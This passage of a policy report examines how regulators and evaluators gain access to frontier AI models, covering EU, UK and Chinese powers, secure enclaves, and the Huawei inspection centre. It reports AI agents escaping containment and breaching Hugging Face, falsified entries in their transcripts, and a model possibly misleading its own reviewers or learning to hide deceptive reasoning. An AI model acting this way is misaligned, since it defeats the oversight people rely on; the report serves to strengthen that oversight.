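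The Act's text supports both readings. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real systems. But the Act defines such testing as testing a company does outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and these companies had meant to keep their models inside one. The Commission's better argument is that developers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if it began only at release. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which may be well before release.

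If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have the least power during the weeks when a company uses a new model internally before releasing it. It could examine the model after release, but by then the company might have changed the model or the environment that failed to contain it.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Many developers have also promised access voluntarily. In July 2025, the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. According to Christoph, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed.

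Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release. The code describes adequate access as including, where appropriate, activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, signatories promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought. They agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings responsibly.

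On paper this is better access than most outsiders have had, but the exceptions are wide. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company initially decides for itself whether either exception applies.

Under the code, the company also chooses the evaluators and negotiates the terms of their work. Under Article 92, the Commission makes those choices, and the findings belong to a public authority that can act on them. Evaluators working under the code cannot order a company to switch off its logs, open its servers or provide activations. If they ask for activations and the company decides these are not appropriate, they can complain to the AI Office.

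The code still carries some legal weight. A company that breaks its commitments under the code will find it harder to use it as proof of compliance. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while companies that did not sign can expect more requests for information. The Commission could also use a failed evaluation under the code as a reason to start its own.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

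The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and binding requests, and a developer that ignores a request risks a fine.

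*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Writing to so many companies at once lets the AI Office compare them and notice when one developer tests much less than its rivals.

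In October, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about their escaped agents. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. The Commission asked about each time a model had breached containment, whether any of these breaches affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed questions.

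On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet ordered access to either company's models over the incidents, and nobody knows how a developer would respond to such an order.

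Documents may be the right place to start in these two cases, because logs and security records would show how the agents escaped, while a fresh examination of the model might not. If the answers are incomplete, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 on that ground and ask for access to the infrastructure as well as the model.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests that a fine would take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of those rules taking effect, and issued its first fine under the Act two years later. Developers could release several generations of frontier models in that time, so emergency measures and binding commitments from a company may affect a model's safety sooner than a fine could.

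### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model, so it could not overrule Anthropic's refusal in September 2026. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but it introduced no such bill in the following year and a half.

The institute has done a good deal of testing under the voluntary arrangement. Companies benefit from its expertise, particularly in security, and may share more with an organisation that cannot fine them. But they can withhold access when they are in a hurry or expect a bad result, which is when a reviewer would most want it.

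Two other British authorities can compel information in their own fields. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services such as social networks and search engines. It can demand documents, interview staff and commission a report from an outside specialist. It can also require a company to let officials watch remotely, in real time, how an algorithm works or performs in a test Ofcom specifies. Ofcom can fine a company that refuses up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests.

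These powers cover only some AI products. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation of X over sexualised images that people had made with the Grok chatbot. Ofcom could examine what happened on the social network, but said the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the rules on illegal content. That change would not give Ofcom a general power to check whether a model could evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

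The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has similar powers over companies it has designated as having lasting market power in a digital activity. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can make such a company run a test or change how its service works for some users so that officials can study the effect. It can fine a company up to 1% of worldwide turnover for refusing, with further penalties for each day of delay. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, including the AI summaries in its results, but left out the Gemini assistant.

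Parliament has therefore accepted that a regulator may order a live test of a company's software. A law on frontier AI could copy many of the same provisions. Parliament would still have to decide whether to give the powers to the institute, which could damage its cooperative relations with developers, or to a separate regulator, which would need the institute's expertise.

### China

China requires approval before the public can use many generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, set the rules with six other agencies in the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, the company submits its material to the provincial office of the CAC, which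 tests the service before the national office decides whether to approve it. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard published in February 2024 describes the assessment. The company, or an outside firm it hires, tests the model with at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The company must also check samples of its training data.

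The list of risks in the Chinese tests starts with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of individual rights. The tests measure only the finished service with its safeguards on, so approval supports at most a small part of a safety case. But the power to withhold approval is stronger than any power the European Commission has before release.

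After launch, officials can inspect a service under Article 19 of the measures. The company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and provide whatever technical and data support the inspectors need. Unlike the EU's access powers, Article 19 explicitly mentions training data. The Chinese measures do not mention weights, although the EU regulation does. A request for "technical support" could perhaps extend to weights, and a Chinese company would have little practical chance of resisting it.

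The measures exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in China. A developer there could run a powerful model internally without filing it under these rules, much as a European developer might under the research exemption.

### Who may demand what

The fines below are legal maximums.

| Authority | What it may demand | When | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
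| European Commission, Article 91 | Technical documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | At any time since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| European Commission, Article 92 | Access to a model, including source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | The same |
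| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; companies agree to each test | Often before release | None |
| Ofcom | Information, interviews and live tests of regulated online services | When its online safety work requires it | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Information, and tests by designated companies | When its digital markets work requires it | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties |
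| Cyberspace Administration of China, filing | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | Before public launch | No approval to launch |
| Chinese authorities, inspection | Explanations of training data and algorithms, with technical and data support | After launch | Warnings or suspension, and fines under other laws |

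## Choosing between examination at the company, remote access and transfer

A legal power to examine a model leaves open where the examination happens. The European Commission can specify this in each order, and voluntary agreements have to settle it too. Reviewers can work at the company's offices, connect to the model from their own, run tests inside a secure enclave (protected hardware that hides data and code from the machine's operator), or take a copy of the weights. The choice affects how easily the company could interfere with the tests and how easily someone could steal the model.

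### Four arrangements compared

| | At the company | Remote interface | Jointly controlled enclave | Regulator's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the logs | The company | The company, unless a law or contract says otherwise | Neither side alone; the code they both approve decides what it records | The regulator |
| Who can see the tests | Usually the company | The company, even if it promises not to look | Only the reviewer, if the enclave works as designed | Only the regulator |
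| What can leak | Trade secrets that reviewers remember or carry out | The model's abilities, through heavy querying or a stolen login | Anything that a flaw in the enclave exposes | The whole model, permanently |
| What the company can withhold | Records, staff and models outside the agreed scope | Versions and internals that the interface does not offer | Anything it chooses not to load | Later versions, filters, documents and the software needed to run the model |
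| Work it suits | Logs, internal documents, interviews and incidents | Long testing campaigns and fine-tuning | Secret tests that reviewers can write in advance | Tests that the company must not be able to watch or alter |

On-site reviewers can read documents that a company would never send out and can question the people who wrote them. NASA's team at Toyota worked this way and got quick answers, although some of what it believed about the hardware was apparently wrong. Remote access is better for testing that takes months, because reviewers can work with their own staff and tools.

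A copy gives the regulator the most independence but also creates the greatest danger. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), uses this case as an example of accidental exposure. Hackers have also stolen secrets from governments, so an official copy is not necessarily safer. The copy also goes out of date as soon as the company trains the model further.

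### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of an on-site review is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 29 July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. These left out four things that a reviewer checking a safety case would want to know: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

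OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts of the agents' work, then received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its first draft, the team warned that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the records were.

OpenAI invited the team back for two days in early August, and the team tested the records for gaps. It took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

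For a third visit in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search whose rule METR could inspect. The team already had some of these, and the new ones brought its total to about 1,300. They came from agents that METR believes sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. With the fuller set, the team could reconstruct the order of events, and it found that some transcripts contained falsified entries. Reviewers should therefore ask how a company selected its records and test the selection against a second source, as METR did.

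After the third visit, the team still could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. The team could read what the model had done, but could not test whether it would have behaved differently under other instructions. The team also had to request each dataset because it could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the team delegated most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free use. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the breach, and METR concedes that it could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. A regulator should plan to use another developer's model for this work, on machines that cannot send the transcripts elsewhere.

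OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' chains of thought, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR kept the right to state publicly whether unexplained redactions had affected its conclusions, and said they had not. That right gives readers some protection against a misleading report, but they cannot judge the missing material themselves.

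METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still running, supplied transcripts that it said were unredacted, and made nine researchers available for questions. When METR showed that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided more. METR took no payment other than free use of OpenAI's models.

The review can instead be judged too restricted to count as independent. OpenAI chose the period examined, selected the records and edited the report, and the questions required its agreement. Michael Chen, an adviser to California's Office of Emergency Services, responded by calling for a "third-party deep dive" into OpenAI's findings about misbehaviour in training, according to the newsletter MINT Research. The public record also has gaps outside METR's report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue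 AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own account left out the specific prompt it had given the agents.

Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from METR, which says in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about the limits of the data makes them more credible. But a regulator could not properly work on these terms, because it would need to choose its own questions and decide what to publish.

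### Hiding weights behind an interface

Structured access is a more limited form of de facto white-box access. The company's server runs approved operations and returns only the results. A reviewer might have the server record the model's activations on 1,000 prompts, train a probe on them and return the probe's accuracy at detecting deception.

The company can also limit how much data leaves the server. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. If the interface releases at most ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to extract a full copy, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. The limit does much less to stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers, because text takes up far less space than the weights.

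This arrangement protects the weights but exposes the tests, because the company's server has to read a prompt to run it. The company could then train a later model on the prompts, perhaps by accident, and inflate that model's scores. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google say that contracts and promises not to keep logs have long kept outsiders' tests confidential. A reviewer has little way to check whether this is true.

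### How an enclave hides both

An enclave can keep the tests secret from the company as well as the weights from the reviewer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a method that relies on special features of the processor:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
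2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who inspects the machine's memory sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave and signs it. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. The company and the reviewer each compare the fingerprint with that of software they have already examined. If it matches, the company sends in the weights and the reviewer sends in the tests, over encrypted connections.
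5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the tests and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.

Each side may also need to hide some of its code. The company's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and the reviewer's grading code can reveal the test. But hidden code could leak the other side's data. Trask and colleagues let each side black out passages if an automatic check confirms that those passages use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of the approved operations can send data out of the enclave.

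The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried an early version with Anthropic in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The computation took just over a minute, according to MINT Research. The trial was a useful rehearsal, but it involved no confidential material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the main goal of protecting real confidential assets. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops the software used in both the trial and its successor.

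That successor was a 2026 pilot by Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed before. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own secret prompts.

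MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot showed that two organisations could use the method with real secrets, but the public learned nothing from it about whether the model was safe.

### Costs and unsolved problems

Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead, but do not report measuring it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. A regulator could reduce this work by using one standard agreement and reusing approved code, but a company that changes its software often would still need frequent reviews.

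The pilot also fell short of its own design. Gemini relied on proprietary components that the team could not replace in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not verify the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it and comparing fingerprints, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a cooperative trial. A regulator investigating Google for deception should not accept the same arrangement, because Google would be supplying part of the proof that it could not see the tests.

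Scale is another problem. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 25 such processors just to hold its weights, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues leave such clusters to future work.

Enclaves can also have ordinary software faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of enclaves that process private messages with AI. The review found 28 problems, including eight severe ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. An authority should commission a similar review before it trusts an enclave with classified tests or a company's weights.

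Even a perfect enclave would not stop a company from loading a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The attestation covers only the software, so the reviewer still has to compare fingerprints of the weights. Because both sides must approve code before it runs, a reviewer who notices something strange cannot immediately run a new experiment. Enclaves are therefore best for fixed tests that would lose their value, or become dangerous, if they leaked. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that evaluators could use classified material without sharing it with developers.

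### RUSI's ratings of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 specialists, including staff from AI companies, to rate how much each kind of access would help an attacker. A high rating means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
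|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and test results the least risky. The ratings are a sensible checklist for planning a review, but they are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative. Google supported the project, which considered private evaluators but excluded government regulators.

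The ratings also barely reflect where the reviewer works, which can change the risk a great deal. A reviewer who fine-tunes a disposable copy on an isolated machine cannot tamper with the version that customers use. The remaining danger is that someone steals or misuses the altered copy. A company could cite the high rating to refuse fine-tuning, but isolation would often be a better response.

Most of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are standard in computer security, such as hardware login keys, accounts that expire automatically, environments that block exports, and a check afterwards that the company has closed every account. They also recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, but this conflicts with keeping tests secret unless the authority or a neutral third party holds the logs under seal.

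### Evaluators stationed inside companies

A visiting team usually arrives after the events it wants to understand. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to Forlini, and METR's team arrived nine days later. An evaluator based at the company might have obtained records sooner or asked for controlled tests of the model before OpenAI shut it down. But the evaluator might also have missed the breach, as OpenAI's own staff did for about a week.

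The case for permanent evaluators is stronger when they follow a model's training. MINT Research summarises a proposal from Apollo Research for outsiders to examine the decisions a developer makes during training, including which data it adds and how it responds to warning signs. For example, if staff see a model reasoning about deception, they might train it on more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once might be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to hide such reasoning. An evaluator who sees only the final model could miss this. Permanent evaluators can ask about each decision while staff still remember it. They can also work while training continues, so their examination need not delay a release.

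Evaluators who spend months with a company may come to share its assumptions or depend on its goodwill. METR felt some of this pressure on a project with only six days on site. The problem appeared more serious in banking. After the financial crisis, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by the finance professor David Beim found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, has traditionally limited how many years they can spend at one plant.

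AI evaluators may be especially exposed to this pressure because the companies they examine are among their most likely future employers. A public authority could appoint and pay evaluators itself, move them between companies, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have examined. Colleagues who never visit the company could check their conclusions. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. That would remove one source of dependence, but not the effect of working alongside company staff every day.

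### A procedure for choosing

An authority can choose an arrangement for each claim in a safety case by working through these steps:

1. **Locate the evidence that could refute the claim.** If it is in documents, logs or employees' memories, send reviewers to the company. If they need to follow decisions throughout training, station them there.
2. **If the evidence is in the model's behaviour or internals, try a remote interface.** Check that it offers the right version of the model, the necessary operations and enough speed. If the company will not provide these remotely, ask for them on an isolated machine at its offices.
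3. **Decide whether the company can see the tests.** If that would spoil them or reveal classified information, use an enclave for tests that reviewers can write in advance. For improvised tests, or a model too large for an enclave, use an isolated machine whose logs the authority controls.
4. **Consider a copy only as a last resort.** The authority should have specific reasons to distrust the other arrangements, and should be able to run the model and protect it at least as well as the company does. If it cannot, it should leave the weights where they are and record what it was unable to check.
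5. **Fix the terms before work begins.** The company should preserve the relevant models and logs, explain how it selects records, and let reviewers widen their questions when they find gaps. The authority should make the final decision on redactions.

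## Government centres that examine code from distrusted suppliers

Britain put permanent inspectors inside a technology company long before Apollo Research proposed doing so at AI developers. From November 2010, specialists at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined equipment that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei sold to British phone and broadband companies. The government feared that China might use the equipment to spy on British networks or disrupt them. The centre had source code, vetted staff, state backing and years to work, so its record shows what access can achieve when reviewers have plenty of time.

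### Huawei's payroll, the government's vetting

Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee heavily criticised the operation in 2013 (Taipei Times, 2016). The committee wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government left them at Huawei, partly because employees could get code and answers from the company more easily. In 2014, the government created an Oversight Board to protect the staff's independence.

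The British state controlled who worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the appointment of senior managers and sponsored all staff for Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), three recruits failed vetting after they had started work and had to leave.

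Staff could request source code, hardware and design information, and tested products on working replicas of British operators' networks. Huawei was supposed to deliver code within 30 days and hardware within 12 weeks, but sometimes missed these deadlines. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) recorded 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 completed product evaluations that year. The NCSC approved the annual programme and wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least every two years.

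The centre, which Huawei paid for, normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, the centre could delay telling Huawei the full details, and it did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the operators. The board reported to the National Security Adviser each year and published its report. Its members agreed the 2018 and 2019 reports unanimously and saw no need for a confidential annex. The criticism in those reports is harder to dismiss as political because Huawei's representatives accepted it.

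The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns. But that independence depended partly on a letter in which Huawei delegated control of budgets and hiring to the centre's managing director. The letter expired in December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it. In the same year a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). An AI authority that placed evaluators on a developer's payroll would do better to secure in law their director's control of budgets and hiring and its own power to choose what they examine.

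### Proving that the code matches the network

Software called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. A reviewer in Banbury who reads the source code learns about Britain's networks only if the same code produced the binaries running in them. Establishing this is called showing binary equivalence, or build equivalence, and it takes several steps:

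1. Huawei supplies all of a product's source code, along with the tools and settings it used to build the product.
2. The centre builds its own binary from that material.
3. Reviewers compare their binary with the one Huawei distributes. The two need not be identical, since a build may record the time it was made, for example, but reviewers must be able to explain every difference.
4. Reviewers check that operators have installed the same binary.

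The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed because it did not have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, which meant the centre had spent years reviewing incomplete code.

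Access to the full code also revealed that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own software. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Huawei and the centre chose four products for a pilot, and by the 2018 report they had made the build of one product repeatable. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software that did not fit their networks.

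By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, which gave confidence in those products. But Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The NCSC wanted Huawei to redesign its build process so that every release would be reproducible.

Even a perfect match would have shown only that reviewers had the right code, and they still had to judge its quality.

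### Why years of access brought only limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board gave only "limited assurance". The centre had lacked a reliable link between the code it examined and Huawei's products since 2011, so the earlier confidence was probably too high. A regulator reading a favourable review of an AI model should ask whether the reviewers verified that the model they examined matches the deployed one.

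The code itself was poor. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of Huawei's software for 4G base stations, expecting the newer one to show the benefits of an improvement programme. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, spanning four versions of the library. The newer one had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

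Some of the code would also have misled anyone who read it quickly. Huawei required programmers to use safe versions of functions that copy data in memory, because unsafe ones can overwrite neighbouring data. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function a name that suggested it was safe. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". The centre had examined the binary as well as the source, so it could count the unsafe functions actually present.

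Reviewers learned a lot by choosing their own samples. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described how it managed software components and presented evidence that staff followed the process. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL and had engineers search the live development database for it. They found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some with known flaws. A reviewer examining an AI company could similarly hear how the company says it keeps records, then name a dataset or safety test and watch staff retrieve its records.

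The centre could find faults but had much less power to get them fixed. In 2016 it reported many of the problems in Huawei's build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. Two years later the centre found the same problems across the company's products. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software, a sum the board described as a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities". When Huawei repaired critical flaws in its fixed broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences.

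The centre's workload also grew for reasons that more access could not address. In 2019 four British operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said the versions came from a single global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and so could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

Despite the "limited assurance", the board said that Britain's networks were no more vulnerable than the year before, and that knowing about the faults helped operators to protect themselves. It regarded the discovery of the faults as a sign that the system was working. That is a reasonable judgement of the inspectors, but the system had also let faulty equipment spread through national networks while the inspectors worked.

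The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) made the stronger claim that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The evidence does not support this, because a deliberate backdoor can look like an ordinary programming mistake, and for most products the centre could not yet confirm that it was reading the right code.

### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

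In January 2020, after two reports had given only limited assurance, the government still allowed Huawei into Britain's 5G networks. It kept the company out of the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the access network, which connects phones to the rest of the system, at 35%. It reversed the decision in July, when the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027.

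American sanctions had changed the NCSC's assessment in May 2020 by restricting the supply of chips that Huawei designed, or other companies made for it, using American technology. The NCSC considered two ways Huawei might respond. It could redesign its products around other companies' chips, but its record in software gave the NCSC little confidence that it would do so safely. Or it could try to replace American technology altogether, using new, untested tools. Huawei's products and those tools would both have needed examining, and the NCSC did not think the centre could hire enough people to do it.

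The American sanctions also threatened the centre directly and nearly ended Britain's access, although neither Britain nor Huawei wanted that. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the sanctions list, so Huawei appeared unable to send it affected equipment, designs or binaries. Huawei and the NCSC kept the centre going by moving it into a separate company in November 2020.

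Code quality contributed to the decision because it was one reason to doubt that Huawei could redesign its equipment safely, but it does not explain why the government treated 5G and fibre broadband differently. The centre had found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed broadband products the year before, yet operators could keep buying its fibre equipment for a transitional period. Britain had only one other major fibre supplier, Nokia, and the NCSC thought that depending on a single company was the greater risk. An AI regulator may face the same difficulty if hospitals or government departments come to rely on a model that then fails its review.

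The government has since ended the board's work, citing "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. In August 2026 it proposed powers to ban risky suppliers from sectors such as energy, water and health, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. Ministers could act without naming the supplier. Unlike the Huawei reports, a secret ban would not let operators and the public see the technical grounds for official distrust.

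### Microsoft, Kaspersky and TikTok

Other companies have offered inspection to reassure governments, usually on terms the companies set. Microsoft has let governments examine its source code since 2003 and opened its first transparency centre in 2014, at its headquarters near Seattle. Officials can study code for products such as Windows on Microsoft's premises but cannot take it away. This protects Microsoft's property, but millions of lines of code are hard to understand in a short visit. Officials who only read the code must also trust that Microsoft builds its products from it.

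The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky addressed that second weakness. In 2017 the American government ordered its agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products, and the following year the company opened a centre in Zurich. Reviewers there can examine source code and updates, and can rebuild the software to compare it with the released version. The United States nevertheless banned the company from selling its software to American customers in 2024. Officials worried about what Russia might force Kaspersky to do later, for instance through an update, and inspecting existing code could not rule that out.

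TikTok offered to go further to persuade American officials that its Chinese parent, ByteDance, could not misuse the video app. Under its plan, the American software company Oracle would inspect the source code, build the app itself and send it to the app stores. This would have largely solved the equivalence problem for the app, because the reviewer would have made the binary that users installed. The main practical objection was the amount of code to review. The Justice Department told a court in 2024 that there were about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Officials did not trust ByteDance to comply in the meantime, and Congress passed a law requiring it to sell TikTok or face a ban.

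### When the reviewer may be an attacker

Russia also examined the source code of Western software. Reuters reported in June 2017 that companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP had let Russian reviewers inspect the source code of security products as a condition of selling them in Russia. The reviews took place in secure rooms designed to prevent copying. Symantec, an American security company, had stopped cooperating because it thought one of the testing laboratories was too close to the Russian government.

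That October, Reuters revealed that a Russian laboratory had reviewed ArcSight, a program from Hewlett Packard Enterprise that the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Former employees and outside experts feared that the review could have shown Russia how to avoid detection. The company said the review took place at one of its own sites outside Russia and that no code had left the building. Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of an attack that the review had made possible, but the danger was plausible and hard to disprove, since an intelligence service that found a useful flaw would keep quiet about it.

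Other countries could have suspected the same of the Banbury centre. GCHQ gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting British networks, and through the centre it learned early of hundreds of flaws in equipment that much of the world used. Reporting most of them promptly to Huawei was a good safeguard, and an AI authority with links to an intelligence agency should have a similar rule.

The rule would protect a model less well than it protects a router. A secure room can stop reviewers from copying weights, but a reviewer with white-box access could find a prompt that defeats the safeguards and memorise it. Huawei could rewrite a faulty function once it knew about it, whereas an AI company can block a particular prompt but may have no reliable way to remove the weakness behind it.

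### What changes with AI weights

Part of the equivalence problem is easier to solve for AI because the weights are what runs. A reviewer can examine them directly and prove that the tested model is the released one largely by comparing files. The software around the model still needs the kind of build check that the centre attempted.

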